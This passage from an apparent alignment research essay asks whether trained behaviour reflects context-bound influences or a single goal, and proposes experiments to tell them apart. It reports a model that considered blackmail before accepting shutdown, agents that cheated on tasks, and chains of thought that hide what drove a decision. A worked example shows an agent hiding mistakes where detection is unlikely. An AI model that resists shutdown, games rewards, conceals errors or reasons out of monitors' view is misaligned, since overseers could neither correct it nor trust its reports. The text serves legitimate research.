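Such an analysis would have to avoid treating a list of considerations as proof that separate parts of the network produced them. After training on advice about dilemmas, the model that Kutasov and colleagues studied considered blackmail, weighed it against privacy and legitimate oversight, and decided to comply with its shutdown. This might be several shards bidding for different plans, but an agent with a single utility function could also list the advantages and disadvantages of each plan, just as a company that aims only to make money might list costs and revenues.

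The reasons a model writes down may also differ from the causes of its behavior. Agents in Vaid's experiments often wrote that they cheated because earlier cheats had been accepted. Vaid treats the label experiments as stronger evidence than these explanations, because they changed the supposed cause and measured the effect. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from Anthropic, found that models' reasoning often leaves out what influenced their answers. The problem may be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

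Researchers can still use chains of thought to find hypotheses to test. If a chain of thought gives the team's acceptance of cheating as the reason for cheating, researchers can remove that acceptance from the scenario and see whether the cheating stops. They can also edit the chain of thought, for example by deleting a consideration, and check whether the decision changes.

### Broad triggers and changing circumstances

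Trained behavior that carries over to many contexts is only weak evidence for a single goal, because one shard can have a broad trigger. Suppose a model is equally likely to admit a mistake or hide it, and training adds a shard that raises the score for admitting it by 3. Under the additive formula, the model will admit its mistakes 95 percent of the time whenever the shard is active. If the trigger is "someone is reviewing my code", the change appears only in code reviews, but if it is "someone is relying on my work", the change also appears in medical advice and customer emails. Training has added one influence and left the model's other values alone, even in the second case, where an observer might conclude that the model has acquired an honest character.

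If a trained behavior stays confined to the context it was trained in, that is weak evidence for shards, because an agent with a fixed goal can also act differently when circumstances change. Suppose an agent cares only about what people think of its work. Hiding a mistake is worth 4 if it succeeds and −10 if the agent is caught, and admitting the mistake is worth 0. In code reviews, half of all hidden mistakes are discovered, so hiding one is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 on average. In emails, only one in ten is discovered, so hiding one is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6. The agent will therefore admit mistakes in code reviews and hide them in emails, with the same utility function in both. Training that seemed to teach it honesty in code reviews may only have taught it how often reviewers catch mistakes.

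When a trained behavior doesn't carry over to new contexts, it can also mean that training failed to teach the intended goal. In the maze experiments on goal misgeneralization, someone who measured only how often the mouse reached the cheese would have missed that its tendency to go to the corner had carried over.

### Changing only the context of reinforcement

To find out whether reinforcement ties behavior to context, researchers would have to compare training histories that match in everything except the contexts in which they reward a behavior. They could start with two copies of one model and give both the same mixture of programming tasks and customer emails. The first copy would earn extra reward for admitting mistakes in programming tasks, and the second would earn it for admitting them in emails. The total reward for admissions would be the same. The results might look like this:

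| Model | Admits mistakes in programming | Admits mistakes in emails |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% |
| Extra reward in programming | 90% | 60% |
| Extra reward in emails | 60% | 90% |

In this example, the rate rises by 50 points in the rewarded context and by 20 in the other, so 40 percent of the effect carries over. If training had shaped one honest character, both copies should admit mistakes about equally often in both contexts. If it had built influences completely tied to context, the rate in the other context would stay at 40 percent. Comparing the two copies also helps control for mistakes being easier to admit in emails.

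Published experiments come close to this design in different ways. Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code the same and changed the requests, but they trained the model by imitation. Li and colleagues kept the fine-tuning the same and changed the earlier documents. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement and left the users' requests unchanged, but added descriptions of tools the model didn't need and varied the system prompts (the developer's standing instructions). The model then improved faster on the agentic tests. This shows that a wider range of contexts helps, but not whether rewarding the same behavior in a different context would have produced different values.

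A difference between the two copies could still come from their beliefs, since each might have learned in which context admitting a mistake earns reward. Researchers could check this by telling both copies that nobody will grade the next task and that admitting a mistake will have the same consequences in either context, then confirming that the copies understand. A copy with a single goal should then stop favoring the context in which it earned extra reward, while a shard tied to that context should keep its influence. The experiment would also need several training runs for each copy, because models trained with identical rewards can turn out differently by chance.
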